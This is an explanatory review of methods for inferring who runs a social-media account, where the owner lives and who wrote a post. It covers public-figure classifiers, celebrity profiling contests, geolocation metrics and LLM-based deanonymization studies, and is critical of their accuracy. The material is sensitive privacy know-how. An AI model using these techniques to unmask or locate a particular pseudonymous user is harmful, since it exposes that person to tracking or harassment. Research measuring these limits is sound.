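# Identifying Public Figures and Locating Social-Media Users from Their Posts: Methods and Accuracy Limits

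## What is guessed from posts and how the guesses are scored

Content-based inference means guessing a fact about an account's owner from the account's posts, without private records like the platform's login data. Researchers built much of the software for it to study crowds, with questions such as where a disaster was hitting hardest, how opinion on a public-health measure differed between cities, or whether news agencies or bots were driving a rumour. The same software also works on a single account, which affects its owner's privacy.

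Take an invented account, slackwater_kit, on X, the site that was Twitter until 2023. The profile shows no real name and gives the location as "the other Halifax". Three of the posts read:

> Third ferry cancelled this week. Fog so thick I can't see Dartmouth from the boardwalk.

> Forty essays on the Corn Laws marked tonight. Thirty-one of them think it was about sweetcorn.

> Viola out of its case for the first time since the divorce. The cat has left the room. Thanks @fennwick_strings for the new bridge.

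This is a pseudonymous account: the owner posts under a stable name that is not the real one. Four questions arise about that owner.

Nothing in Kit's posts suggests that Kit is a public figure, meaning a person or body known to a wide public. Software can classify a user as a public figure or not, or it can pick a role from a list. Huang and Carley (2020) did both in *Discover Your Social Identity from What You Tweet*, using seven roles: news media, reporters, government officials, celebrities, companies, sport and ordinary people.

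*Celebrity Profiling* (Wiegmann, Stein and Potthast, 2019) describes author profiling as predicting personal traits from writing style, usually gender, age, native language and personality. The content of posts also reveals traits. A reader would guess that Kit is a divorced history teacher, probably past thirty, and Kit's posts mention the divorce. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) used language models to infer location, income and sex from Reddit users' text, where any remark may be a clue.

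How hard it is to identify Kit depends on what the guesser already has. In closed-set attribution, the guesser chooses from a given list of candidates, such as the sixty teachers at a known school. In open-world attribution, there is no list. Matching one profile against a large pool of others, which may or may not include the right one, falls between the two. The answer can also be an account rather than a person. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), models attributed Reddit comments, and the correct answer was a username. Someone who traces an unsigned paragraph to slackwater_kit still does not know the teacher's name.

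A user's home location is the place where they are assumed to live, usually given as a city or a pair of coordinates. Zheng, Han and Sun (2017), in *A Survey of Location Prediction on Twitter*, distinguish it from the place a post was sent from and from any place the post mentions. All three differ in the ferry post, where Kit mentions Dartmouth, writes from the boardwalk and, if the Dartmouth is the one across the harbour in Nova Scotia, lives somewhere in Halifax, Canada. Home location is also a trait, but it has its own literature and scores because the answer is a point on a map, so a guess can be wrong by a short or a long distance.

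### Which evidence counts as content

The words and images that Kit posts are content. A photo can be as informative as text. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (Li, 2026) lists road signs, architecture, terrain and storefronts among the cues recent models use to infer a place.

Metadata is the account information other than posts, such as the profile's location field, the time zone and the language setting. It also includes geotags, which are coordinates or place names that the user or the user's device attaches to a post. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) describes a feature, which X began rolling out in November 2025, that publicly displays an account's country, joining date and username changes. X infers the country from aggregated IP addresses, the network addresses of the user's devices, according to help text quoted by Social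 Media Today. A label reading "Canada" would settle which Halifax Kit means, but a guess that relied on it would be using metadata and so wouldn't measure how much the posts reveal.

The mention network links users who mention each other or the same third user. It helps with location because friends in real life tend to mention each other often. Huang and Carley (2019), in *A Hierarchical Location Prediction Neural Network for Twitter User Geolocation*, built such a network, but on two of their three datasets they first removed any account that more than ten different users had mentioned. The reason is that two people who mention the same pop star could live anywhere, while two customers who mention the same violin repairer probably live near each other. Although the network is built from posts, it does not count as content because the clue lies in other people's accounts.

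Published studies do not always define "content" the same way. The 2020 study by Huang and Carley calls an approach "content based" even though it reads the profile description as well as the posts. Their 2019 location model takes seven inputs: post text, profile description, profile location, name, language, time zone and mention network. Only the post text is content in the narrow sense, so an accuracy figure for all seven inputs together does not measure how much Kit's posts reveal.

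### Where the right answers come from

Researchers score a guess against ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. Because no register records who lives where or who runs which account, they rely on what users and platforms have disclosed. People who disclose this information may differ from people who do not.

Geotags are the usual source for home locations. *Changes in Twitter geolocations* (Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds in Twitter's data: a point supplied by the device, and a named place that the user picked from a list of nearby places. In June 2019 Twitter announced the end of precise tagging in ordinary posts. According to X's *Post location FAQs*, location is now off by default, users may attach a label such as a city or neighbourhood, and exact coordinates are shared only if users switch them on for a picture taken with the in-app camera or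 post through some outside apps.

Zheng and colleagues list three ways to derive a user's home location from several geotags: take the city that occurs most often, the first valid geotag, or the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest average distance to all the others. Two of the datasets in Huang and Carley's 2019 study use the first geotag. If a Halifax resident's first geotagged post came from a holiday in Lisbon, such a dataset would list Lisbon as their home, and software that correctly answered Halifax would be marked wrong. The other source of home locations is the profile's location field, where users can write anything.

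Many researchers have used Twitter's verified badge to label public figures. Under X's *Legacy Verification policy*, an account had to be authentic, notable and active, and its owner had to confirm an identity through an official website, a government document or an official email address. X began to wind that programme down on April 1, 2023. The blue checkmark now shows that an account has a paid subscription and meets some basic conditions, so researchers can't rebuild the old labels from today's site. The old badge showed that an account had passed a check, but well-known people who never applied for one were labelled as ordinary users. Wiegmann and colleagues counted someone as a celebrity only if they had a badge, a Wikipedia article and an entry in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia.

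Wiegmann and colleagues sort trait labels by whether the post's author or someone else supplied the label, whether it was requested, and whether it came in a fixed form or as free text. A label can come from a questionnaire a user filled in, a remark in one of the user's posts, or a stranger's judgement of the user's age. Users may flatter themselves or lie, strangers may be wrong, and people who agree to fill in questionnaires are not a random sample of users.

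Identity guesses are the hardest to check because anonymous users do not reveal who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of test in which the correct match was known. The first used people who had put the address of their LinkedIn page in their profile on Hacker News, a discussion site. The researchers had a language model strip out names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, then tested whether software could link each account to its LinkedIn page again. The second split a Reddit user's history in two, either by community or by date with a year's gap, and treated the halves as separate accounts. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that a person who posts a LinkedIn address probably never cared much about anonymity, and that two halves of one history resemble each other more than an official account resembles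 its owner's secret one. Both biases would tend to make the task easier than identifying real anonymous users.

### Scoring a label

Suppose software sorts 100 accounts, of which 20 belong to public figures, with this outcome:

| | Software answers "public figure" | Software answers "ordinary" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Ordinary users | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

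Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (12 + 76) / 100, or 88%. That is only 8 percentage points above the 80% that software would score by answering "ordinary" every time.

Precision is the share of guesses that are right. The software picked out 16 accounts, and 12 of them were public figures, so precision is 75%. Recall is the share of all findable targets that the software finds, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary users it wrongly picks out, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Recall and the false positive rate each use one row of the table, but precision uses both, so it changes with the base rate, the share of accounts that belong to public figures.

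Macro-F1 gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. For each class one takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and then averages over the classes. Public figures score 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67. For ordinary users precision is 76/84 and recall 76/80, which gives 0.93. The macro-F1 is therefore 0.80, and the software that always answers "ordinary" drops to 0.44, because it scores zero on public figures.

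Some researchers use the name macro F1 for a different calculation, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall across the classes. Opitz (2024) warns in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that both versions are in use. They agree to within 0.004 in the table above, but they can differ much more. Suppose there are 10 public figures and 990 ordinary users, and the software labels everyone a public figure except 10 of the ordinary users. Averaging the F1 scores gives 0.02 for this nearly worthless output, while the other formula gives 0.505. The gap is close to the largest possible, which Opitz and Burst (2019) put at 0.5 in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*.

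Precision and recall matter most when software may decline to answer. If it tries to match 100 pseudonymous profiles to named ones, offers names for 40 and gets 36 right, its precision is 36/40, or 90%, and its recall is 36/100, or 36%. If it is set to require more confidence before answering, it might offer only 20 names, all correct, which would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to 20%. Researchers therefore often report recall at a fixed precision.

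Lermen and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the probability that the software guesses wrongly instead of abstaining, which would be 4 in 100 in the example. The standard rate is calculated from profiles that have no match, and the example has none. If 50 such profiles were added and the software wrongly named someone for 3 of them, the standard false positive rate would be 3/50, or 6%, and precision would fall from 90% to 84% (36 of 43).

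Scoring guessed names also requires a rule for what counts as a match. Desai and colleagues mostly required names to match exactly, ignoring differences in titles, accents and punctuation. For one large set of peer reviews, they also accepted abbreviated first names, and for a paper with several authors, they accepted the name of any one of them.

### Scoring a distance

Location software usually picks a city or a grid cell, which researchers convert to coordinates and compare with the true ones. For example, five guesses might miss by 3, 18, 95, 240 and 4,450 km. The last is roughly the distance from Halifax, Nova Scotia, to Halifax, Yorkshire, and a program would miss by that much if it placed Kit in the wrong Halifax.

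If only the guesses for the first two users name the right city, plain accuracy is 2/5, or 40%. Acc@161 is the share of users placed within 161 km (100 miles) of their true location, so it also counts the 95 km miss as correct and rises to 3/5, or 60%. Despite the similar notation, Acc@3 is the share of users for whom the right answer is among the software's first three guesses.

The median error is the middle value of the five, 95 km. The mean error is their average:

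$$\frac{3 + 18 + 95 + 240 + 4450}{5} \approx 961 \text{ km}.$$

Four of the five guesses are off by an average of 89 km, and the fifth, on the wrong side of the Atlantic, raises the mean to 961 km. If that guess had landed 450 km away, the mean would fall to 161 km, while the median and Acc@161 would not change. A low median with a high mean therefore suggests software that is usually close but occasionally picks the wrong continent. That may be acceptable for a regional average, but someone acting on a single account cannot tell from either number whether its guess is close.

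### The programs that make the guesses

Word-count classifiers use how often each word occurs and ignore word order. A common weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's count in one document by $\log(N/n_t)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word, so "the" gets almost no weight and "Dartmouth" gets a lot. Naive Bayes combines the probability of each word under each class as if the words were independent. Logistic regression learns a weight for every word and turns the weighted sum into a probability. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes.

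Convolutional and recurrent networks take word order into account. A convolutional network slides filters over a few neighbouring words at a time and keeps the strongest responses. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM, processes the text word by word and updates a running state; a Bi-LSTM does this in both directions.

Pretrained transformers such as BERT first learn general patterns of language from a large body of text. They represent each word based on the words around it, so "bridge" has a different representation in a post about a viola than in one about traffic. Researchers then fine-tune the models by continuing the training on labelled examples of a specific task.

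Large language models can do this without such training. Desai and colleagues gave each model one text and one prompt, with no web access, tools or list of candidates, and the model returned a name, the reasons for it and a stated confidence. Lermen and colleagues gave the models more resources, including web search in some tests and a pool of candidate profiles in others. A model may have seen the test texts with names attached during its original training, so a right answer could be recall. Desai and colleagues therefore collected texts that had never been public, or that appeared online after the models' training data ended.

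## Recognising the accounts of public figures

Huang and Carley trained a classifier on Twitter users' self-descriptions and 20 latest tweets, which any visitor to their profiles could see in November 2018. Unlike the researchers' earlier location model, it uses only text, so it is a fair test of how much an account's own words reveal about its owner's standing.

Huang and Carley used Twitter's verified badge as the label. They collected 156,746 verified and 376,371 unverified accounts from Twitter's sample stream, a feed carrying a share of all public tweets. They kept 10,000 accounts for testing, of which 2,926 were verified, so software that labelled every account "ordinary" would be right 70.7% of the time.

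They also built a smaller set by hand for the seven-role task. They took the accounts of media, reporters and officials from official websites, and found the celebrities, companies and sports accounts through Twitter searches. Two people labelled each account independently, and the set includes only the accounts on which the two agreed. This gives clean labels but removes the ambiguous accounts that software would have to classify in ordinary use. The training part has 11,846 accounts and the test part has 1,000, of which 568 belong to ordinary people.

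### How the classifier weighs words and tweets

The classifier first turns every word into a list of 600 numbers. Half come from GloVe, a published table of word vectors, and half from a small convolutional network that slides over the word's letters. The network helps with misspellings and invented words that have no GloVe entry. A Bi-LSTM then adjusts each word's numbers to reflect the words before and after it.

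Attention comes next. For each text, the network multiplies the word vectors by three learned matrices to get three versions of every word, known as the query, the key and the value. It then computes

$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Each entry of $QK^{T}$ scores how strongly one word's query matches another word's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 10 here, keeps the scores moderate, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. In the invented tweet "Proud to back this bipartisan bill", the row for "proud" might have a scaled score of 2 for "bipartisan" and 0 for the five other words. The weight on "bipartisan" would then be $e^2/(e^2+5)$, or about 60%, and each other word would get about 8%. The new vector for "proud" would be mostly the value of "bipartisan".

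Six such heads run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The network combines their outputs and averages them over the words to get one vector per tweet. Because each word's output is a mixture, a word that receives a high weight from many others dominates the average.

The network then applies the same operation to the 20 tweet vectors, which gives a single vector for all the tweets, and once more to that vector and the description's vector. A final layer converts the result into a probability for each class. Huang and Carley show the weights for one government official. In the description, "congressman" and "legislation" had high weights. Among the tweets, two with words like "legislation" and "bipartisan" had the highest weights, and one with general words like "car" had a low weight.

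### What each kind of model scored

Huang and Carley compared this network with simpler models that received the description and tweets as one long document. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Verified or not | Seven roles |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| Support vector machine | 90.6% | 85.9% |
| Convolutional network | 91.5% | 85.9% |
| Bi-LSTM | 93.1% | 86.5% |
| Full model | 94.2% | 89.5% |
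| Full model without tweets | 91.6% | 84.2% |
| Full model without description | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| Full model, pretrained on the badge data | n/a | 91.6% |

A support vector machine trained on word counts comes within four points of the full model. Using word order helps more when there is more training data. The Bi-LSTM beats the support vector machine by 2.5 points on the badge data, which has about 518,000 training accounts, but by only 0.6 points, or six test accounts, on the smaller role data. Removing attention lowers the full model's score modestly, to 93.8% on the badge data and 87.0% on the role data.

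The macro-F1 of naive Bayes on the badge data is 82.8%, which is higher than its accuracy, but the average of two classes' F1 scores can't exceed accuracy. If $E$ is the share of accounts that the software mislabels and $x$ is the share that it correctly places in a class, the F1 of that class is $2x/(2x+E)$. This curve flattens as $x$ grows, so the average over two classes is highest when both have the same $x$, where it equals the accuracy, $1-E$. Unless the figure is a misprint, Huang and Carley probably used the other version of macro-F1, which averages precision and recall over the classes before computing F1. If so, naive Bayes found about 95% of the verified accounts but also labelled about 24% of the unverified ones as verified.

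The rows that leave out either the tweets or the description matter most for content-based inference. The self-description is profile information, so the figure for posts alone is 92.4%. The description alone, a single short text, gives 91.6%. Huang and Carley conclude that tweets are more informative about identity than descriptions, and the order is the same on both datasets. But the two sources overlap heavily, since either one alone gives the classifier most of its accuracy.

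Hand-labelling accounts takes more work than collecting badges, so Huang and Carley also tried transfer learning. They trained the network to predict the badge, then copied everything except the final layer into the seven-role classifier and continued training on the roles. They had kept the role accounts out of the badge data, so the network had not seen the test cases. Accuracy on the roles rose from 89.5% to 91.6%, and macro-F1 from 86.1% to 88.6%. With only 30% of the hand-labelled accounts, the pretrained network reached 90.5% accuracy, higher than the network without pretraining reached with all of them.

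The remaining errors are concentrated among celebrities. The pretrained network recognised 79 of 81 government accounts and 37 of 39 reporters but only 55 of 75 celebrities. It labelled 15 celebrities as ordinary people, including one whose self-description was only "A Virgo". Officials and reporters write about their work, whereas celebrities may post about everyday life. Tweets in rarer languages also caused frequent errors.

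### The same classifier where public figures are rare

Verified accounts made up 29% of the test set because of how Huang and Carley collected it. In their celebrity corpus paper, Wiegmann and colleagues counted 297,878 verified accounts on Twitter's official list in May 2018. Huang and Carley's sample, drawn six months later, included about half that many verified accounts but only a small fraction of the unverified ones.

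Precision depends on this mix. Write $s$ for sensitivity (another name for recall), $c$ for specificity, the share of ordinary users that it leaves alone, and $b$ for the base rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}.$$

If sensitivity and specificity are both 94%, precision is 87% at the test set's base rate. In a set of 100,000 accounts of which 1%, or 1,000, belong to public figures, the classifier would flag 940 of those accounts. It would also flag 6% of the 99,000 ordinary users' accounts, or 5,940. Precision would therefore be 940 out of 6,880, or about 14%.

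The two 94% rates are assumptions, because accuracy alone does not determine them. The full model made 579 errors on 10,000 accounts. If all of them were missed public figures, sensitivity would be 80%, specificity would be 100%, and precision would be 100% at any base rate. If all of them were wrongly flagged ordinary users, sensitivity would be 100%, specificity would be 92%, and precision at a 1% base rate would be 11%. Combined with the accuracy, the model's macro-F1 of 93.1% implies a sensitivity of about 92% and a specificity of about 95%, which gives a precision of 16% at the same base rate. The seven-role test gives similar rates. With the six public roles merged, the pretrained network recognised 407 of 432 public accounts and 535 of 568 ordinary ones, or 94% of each.

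Even a 1% base rate is too high if a public figure means someone with Twitter's old verification badge. The 297,878 verified accounts would be 1% of 30 million accounts, and Twitter had many times that number. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same classifier's precision is 1.5%.

A researcher tracing who spread a rumour can check 6,880 flagged accounts by hand instead of 100,000 and still find nearly all the public figures. But anyone who assumes without checking that a flagged account belongs to a public figure will be wrong about six times out of seven.

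### Labels after paid verification

Nobody can repeat this study on today's site because verification is now paid. The changeover was also untidy, which affects any data from spring 2023. In early April, Twitter put the same message on every badge, stating that the account was either a subscriber or a legacy verified account (Fortune, 2023). On April 20 it began removing the old badges. When New York City's government posted that its account was the authentic one, another account replied claiming to be the only authentic one (The Japan Times, 2023). Some old badges stayed. For example, the novelist Stephen King's profile credited his checkmark to a subscription he did not have (PhoneArena, *Twitter follows through and removes blue checkmarks from legacy verified accounts*, 2023).

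The badge therefore no longer reliably identified public figures, because well-known people lost it and anyone could buy it. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Twitter finally pulls plug on ‘verified’ blue ticks* reports that early buyers used it to pose as other people and businesses. A classifier trained on today's badge would mostly learn what subscribers write about.

Researchers can keep using the 2018 labels, but the tweets are eight years old, and Huang and Carley warn that Twitter's content changes so fast that a working system would need continual retraining. Researchers can also collect accounts from official websites, as Huang and Carley did for officials and reporters. This gives reliable labels for roles that have staff lists, but no labels for musicians.

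Volunteers decide who gets a Wikidata entry, so an entry can label someone as a public figure independently of Twitter verification. Wiegmann and colleagues found 89,451 entries about people that listed a Twitter username, but only 28,454 of those usernames belonged to verified accounts. Some usernames may have been out of date, but with about two thirds of the listed accounts unverified, the two labels cover quite different groups of people.

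Public figures can also be selected by readership. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) took the 1,000 most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia between October 2025 and October 2026, and kept 995 after removing entries that were not individual people. This method selects very famous people, so it doesn't help decide whether a town councillor counts as a public figure.

### Celebrity profiling at PAN

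Recognising that an account belongs to a public figure does not establish what kind of person owns it. PAN, a yearly series of authorship-analysis contests, addressed that question in 2019 and 2020. Teams submit software, and the organisers run it on test accounts that the teams never see.

The material came from the Webis Celebrity Corpus, which Wiegmann and colleagues built by matching the names on verified Twitter accounts to Wikidata entries. They kept 71,706 matches. They checked the method on the 28,454 verified accounts whose usernames Wikidata already listed. It linked 20,579 of them correctly, 124 wrongly and 7,751 not at all, so the links in the corpus are rarely wrong but many celebrities are missing. The corpus leans towards Western and English-speaking people. Some celebrities also have staff who write their tweets. Wiegmann and colleagues argue that this does no harm, since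 a persona approved by the celebrity is still the celebrity's persona. That argument seems more convincing for occupation than for age, because a young assistant may write for a 70-year-old actor.

*Overview of the Celebrity Profiling Task at PAN 2019* (Wiegmann, Stein and Potthast, 2019) describes the 2019 contest, which used 48,335 of these celebrities, with an average of 2,181 tweets each. The software had to predict gender (three classes), occupation (eight classes), fame and birth year. The three fame classes were "rising" (fewer than 1,000 followers), "star" (up to 100,000) and "superstar" (more than 100,000). A predicted birth year counted as correct if it fell within a window that widened with age, from under 3 years for someone born in 2000 to almost 9 years for someone born in 1940.

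The overall score, cRank, is the harmonic mean of the four F1 scores:

$$\text{cRank} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{F_{\text{gender}}}+\frac{1}{F_{\text{birth year}}}+\frac{1}{F_{\text{fame}}}+\frac{1}{F_{\text{occupation}}}}.$$

cRank is the harmonic mean of the scores on the four traits, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. One team scored 0.595, 0.255, 0.480 and 0.340, an ordinary average of 0.418, but its cRank was 0.377 because of its 0.255 on birth year.

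Eight teams submitted working software. The winners, Radivchev and colleagues, took 500 random tweets per celebrity and computed TF-IDF weights for the 10,000 most frequent word pairs. They used support vector machines for fame and occupation and logistic regression for gender and birth year. Their cRank was 0.593, compared with 0.505 for the runner-up and 0.223 for random guessing in proportion to class sizes.

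| Trait | Winner's F1 | Random guessing | Winner's best class | Winner's worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.726 | 0.344 | male, 0.951 | non-binary, 0.307 |
| Birth year | 0.618 | 0.123 | n/a | n/a |
| Fame | 0.551 | 0.341 | star, 0.874 | rising, 0.261 |
| Occupation | 0.515 | 0.125 | sports, 0.895 | professional, 0.214 |

Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this, because always choosing the most common class gives a mean accuracy of 54%, not far behind some of the teams, but a cRank of only 0.136. Rare classes were hard to predict partly because they had so few examples. Only 50 of the 48,335 celebrities were non-binary. Topic also mattered, since athletes, performers and politicians write about recognisable subjects, whereas the "professional" class includes both cooks and plumbers. The software often mistook scientists for politicians or creators. The winning system also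 struggled to distinguish the ages of people born before the 1980s.

Every account in the contest belonged to a celebrity, so the software was sorting celebrities by degree of fame, which is a different task from finding them among ordinary users. It did this poorly. The winner was right 78.4% of the time, while calling everyone a "star" would have been right 75.1% of the time. Follower counts can be looked up directly, so the task was meant to test whether fame shows in the writing, and it showed only faintly.

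Neural networks helped the teams little. Three reported disappointing results with deep learning, and the one team that relied on a neural language model needed eight minutes per celebrity, so the organisers tested its system only on a smaller set of 956. Huang and Carley's results are more mixed. Their plain Bi-LSTM clearly beat word counts only with half a million training accounts, but their full attention network also beat the support vector machine on the small role set, by 3.6 points. Both sets of results predate the large language models that are now standard.

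It is less clear whether celebrity results carry over to people who are not famous. Wiegmann and colleagues tested this for gender. Models that had won earlier PAN contests on general Twitter users scored between 72% and 86% on celebrities, and all but one did about as well as on their own data, or better. A convolutional network trained on celebrities scored 86% on celebrities, about 75% on three of the older datasets and 59% on the fourth. Wiegmann and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models generalise, but 59% is not much better than random guessing. Nobody has run the test for occupation or fame, which ordinary accounts have little of.

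### Guessing from the followers instead

In 2020 the organisers withheld the celebrities' own tweets, so the software had to predict each celebrity's age, gender and occupation from the tweets of ten randomly chosen followers. The organisers' page, PAN's *Celebrity Profiling 2020* (2020), presents this as a step towards profiling users who post nothing themselves. The organisers dropped fame, non-binary gender and four of the eight occupations, and balanced the set by gender and occupation. That left 1,920 celebrities for training and 400 for testing.

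Bevendorff, Ghanem and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of PAN 2020*, report a cRank of 0.577 for the winning system, which profiled celebrities from their followers' tweets. Random guessing scored 0.333, and a simple logistic regression on the followers' tweets scored 0.469. The same regression on the celebrities' own tweets scored 0.631. On occupation, the winner scored 0.707 and the regression on the celebrities' own tweets scored 0.700, a difference too small to be meaningful with 400 people. Age and gender were harder to predict from followers' tweets. The winner scored 0.432 on age and 0.681 on gender, compared with 0.500 and 0.753 for the regression on the celebrities' own tweets.

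A celebrity's followers can therefore reveal the celebrity's occupation even if the celebrity never posts, probably because fans of a footballer talk about football. This wouldn't work nearly as well on slackwater_kit, whose followers may be cousins, colleagues and other viola players. The organisers also excluded every celebrity with fewer than 1,000 followers. Like the mention network, this method is not strictly content-based inference, because the evidence comes from other people's accounts.

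The only follow-up in another language is weak. *Celebrity Profiling on Short Urdu Text using Twitter Followers' Feed* (Hamza, Jafar and Sharjeel, 2025) uses about 20,000 Urdu tweets from ten followers of each of 100 celebrities to predict fame as well as the three traits of 2020. Its results are inconsistent. Accuracy on occupation is 0.4 in the abstract and 0.60 in the results, and the best figure for gender is 0.65, 0.70 or 0.75 depending on the page. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.05, as a test set of 20 people would produce, and with a set that small a single celebrity would shift a score by five points. The study does show that such data can be collected for Urdu, though this is difficult because many South Asian celebrities tweet in English.

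### Labels that come from memory

Researchers now often use large language models for this kind of labelling. The training data for these models usually includes a great deal about any celebrity. If a text contains a famous name, a language model, unlike a word-count classifier, may therefore base its answer on that data even when the text is irrelevant to the question.

Wang and Song measured this in late October 2026 with three models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They wrote short third-person texts and inserted either the name of one of 995 public figures or a control name. Control names shared the figure's first name or surname, differed from the full name by one letter, or were invented and unrelated. Some texts contradicted the facts about the figure, for instance by describing the person as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no occupation, age or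 country, so the only correct label under the instructions was "cannot determine".

All three models followed the text when it contradicted what they had learned, and none gave a remembered label in the standard test. When the text contained no evidence of occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always abstained. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's real occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%, but never did so for invented names. For a text about Sheryl Crow that mentioned only long walks and a vegetable garden, it gave her occupation as "entertainment". Its rate for occupation was 30.7% for people with steady public attention and 7.3% for those who had been in the news for a single month.

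GPT-5.6 Luna supplied 359 labels without evidence, and 354 of them were true, which makes the error hard to catch. The PAN contests took their gender, birth year and occupation labels from Wikidata, and checking against such labels would mark almost all of these answers as correct. A language model that scored well on the celebrity corpus might therefore have inferred traits from the tweets, or it might have found the account owner's name in them and recalled the rest.

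Adding instructions made the results worse. The occupation rate rose to 25.7% when Wang and Song warned that the project would drop inaccurate annotators, and to 29.3% when they promised a bonus for specific answers. Adding "be as accurate as possible" to a prompt may also produce more of these labels.

Their recognition test also has the base-rate problem. When asked whether a bare name belonged to a specific real person they could identify, the models answered yes for 93% to 99% of the public figures. Claude also answered yes for 5% of the invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna for 15% and Gemini for 20%. If 1% of the names in a list were famous, and the models answered yes to the rest as often as they did to the invented names, about 16% of Claude's yes answers and 5% of Gemini's would be right.

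Reminding the model that the person in the text might merely share a famous name removed the remembered labels entirely, as did replacing names with a neutral placeholder. The reminder made GPT-5.6 Luna overcautious about gender, and its accuracy on texts that stated the gender fell from 86% to 78%. The placeholder raised that accuracy to 100%. Even when the name is hidden, a model can still recognise a passage it has seen before and name its author from memory. Wang and Song used short invented texts, so the rates on real timelines could be higher or lower. A researcher can measure them by labelling a sample twice, with and without names, and counting how often the answers differ. In Wang and Song's data, the two versions differed on 12.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's items, 6.3% of Claude's and 1.6% of Gemini's.

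## Deciding which known person wrote a post

Lady Gaga's Twitter account is easy to identify, but it is harder to tell from the words of a single tweet whether it came from her account. Pethe and Skiena (2019), in *The Trumpiest Trump?*, tested this for 15 celebrities, including Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Oprah Winfrey. They wanted to measure how typical a tweet is of its author. No ground truth exists for that, so they trained software to decide whether a given celebrity's account had posted a tweet, and used the software's confidence as the measure.

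Pethe and Skiena trained a separate classifier for each of 15 celebrities to tell that person's tweets from strangers' tweets. Researchers call this yes-or-no task authorship verification. In closed-set attribution, the software would instead choose the author from among the 15.

The researchers kept English tweets from 2008 to 2018 that had more than ten words and no image, and excluded retweets. This left between 1,754 tweets (Bill Gates) and 18,295 (Trump) per celebrity. For the strangers, they collected 1% of Twitter's daily feed and randomly drew as many tweets from it as the celebrity had, so guessing would score 50%. They trained on 70% of the tweets and tested on the rest.

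| Approach | How it decides | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Builds one dictionary of recurring strings from the celebrity's tweets and one from strangers', then checks which shortens the new tweet more | 71.3% |
| Topics | Describes the tweet as a mixture of 500 topics and classifies the mixture | 77.9% |
| Word frequencies | Compares how probable the tweet's words are in the celebrity's tweets and in strangers' | 86.0% |
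| One vector per tweet | Turns the tweet into a list of numbers with BERT and classifies the list | 88.7% |
| One vector per word | Feeds BERT's numbers for each word, in order, to an LSTM | 90.4% |

These are the scores of the best variant of each approach. The last approach scored 90.37% and was the most accurate for 13 of the 15 celebrities. Its accuracy ranged from 79.7% for J. K. Rowling to 97.3% for Modi. But it beat word frequencies by only 4.4 percentage points, so most of the information that identifies an author is in which words they use.

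Some of the information that identifies an author has little to do with style. The actor Amitabh Bachchan numbers his tweets, and the classifier for his account gave a score of 0.9996 out of 1 to a tweet that begins "T 2843" and 0.0002 to an unnumbered one. It was right 96.3% of the time, but it may have learned to rely mainly on the numbering. A proverb posted by Trump's account scored 0.0013 as a Trump tweet, which counts as an error even though the words weren't his.

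Accuracy also depends on which strangers' tweets a classifier is trained on. When Pethe and Skiena drew a new random set for each of 40 training rounds, one of their BERT classifiers became 2.6 points more accurate on strangers' tweets and 1.1 points more accurate overall.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had passed a quiz about a celebrity also judged 20 pairs of that celebrity's tweets. Each pair had one of the 50 tweets the software scored highest and one of the 50 it scored lowest, and workers picked the more characteristic one. They agreed with the software 70.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement ranged from 55.8% for Barack Obama to 85.0% for Lady Gaga. Both tweets in a pair came from the celebrity's account, so this comparison tests whether the scores match people's sense of what is typical, not whether people can recognise an author.

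### Candidates, amount of text and topic

In closed-set attribution, accuracy falls quickly as the list of candidates grows. Green and Sheppard (2013), in *Comparing Frequency- and Style-Based Features for Twitter Author Identification*, chose 12 people who tweeted about finance and trained support vector machines on 60 tweets from each. The software attributed single tweets correctly 92.4% of the time with two candidates, 58.3% with five and 40.5% with all twelve, compared with 8.3% for guessing among twelve. It correctly attributed 66% of the tweets by one man, who began almost every tweet by addressing another user, but only 18% of those by another, who used a wide variety of formats.

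Green and Sheppard chose authors from one field so that a tweet's subject wouldn't reveal who wrote it. They compared word counts with 86 style markers, such as tweet length, capital letters and punctuation. With two authors and 900 tweets from each, the style markers scored 92.3% and the word counts 76.7%. Words alone did much better for Pethe and Skiena, probably because a basketball player and a random stranger also write about different subjects.

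Topic words can mislead a classifier when the topic changes. A classifier that had learned to link slackwater_kit with "ferry" and "Corn Laws" might miss Kit's post about a recipe and credit Kit with a colleague's post about the Corn Laws. *POSNoise* (2020) proposes replacing topic words with their parts of speech while keeping the words on a fixed list of style words. "Fog so thick I can't see Dartmouth from the boardwalk" might become "noun so adjective I can't verb noun from the noun". This method removes most of a short post along with its topic, so it needs more text.

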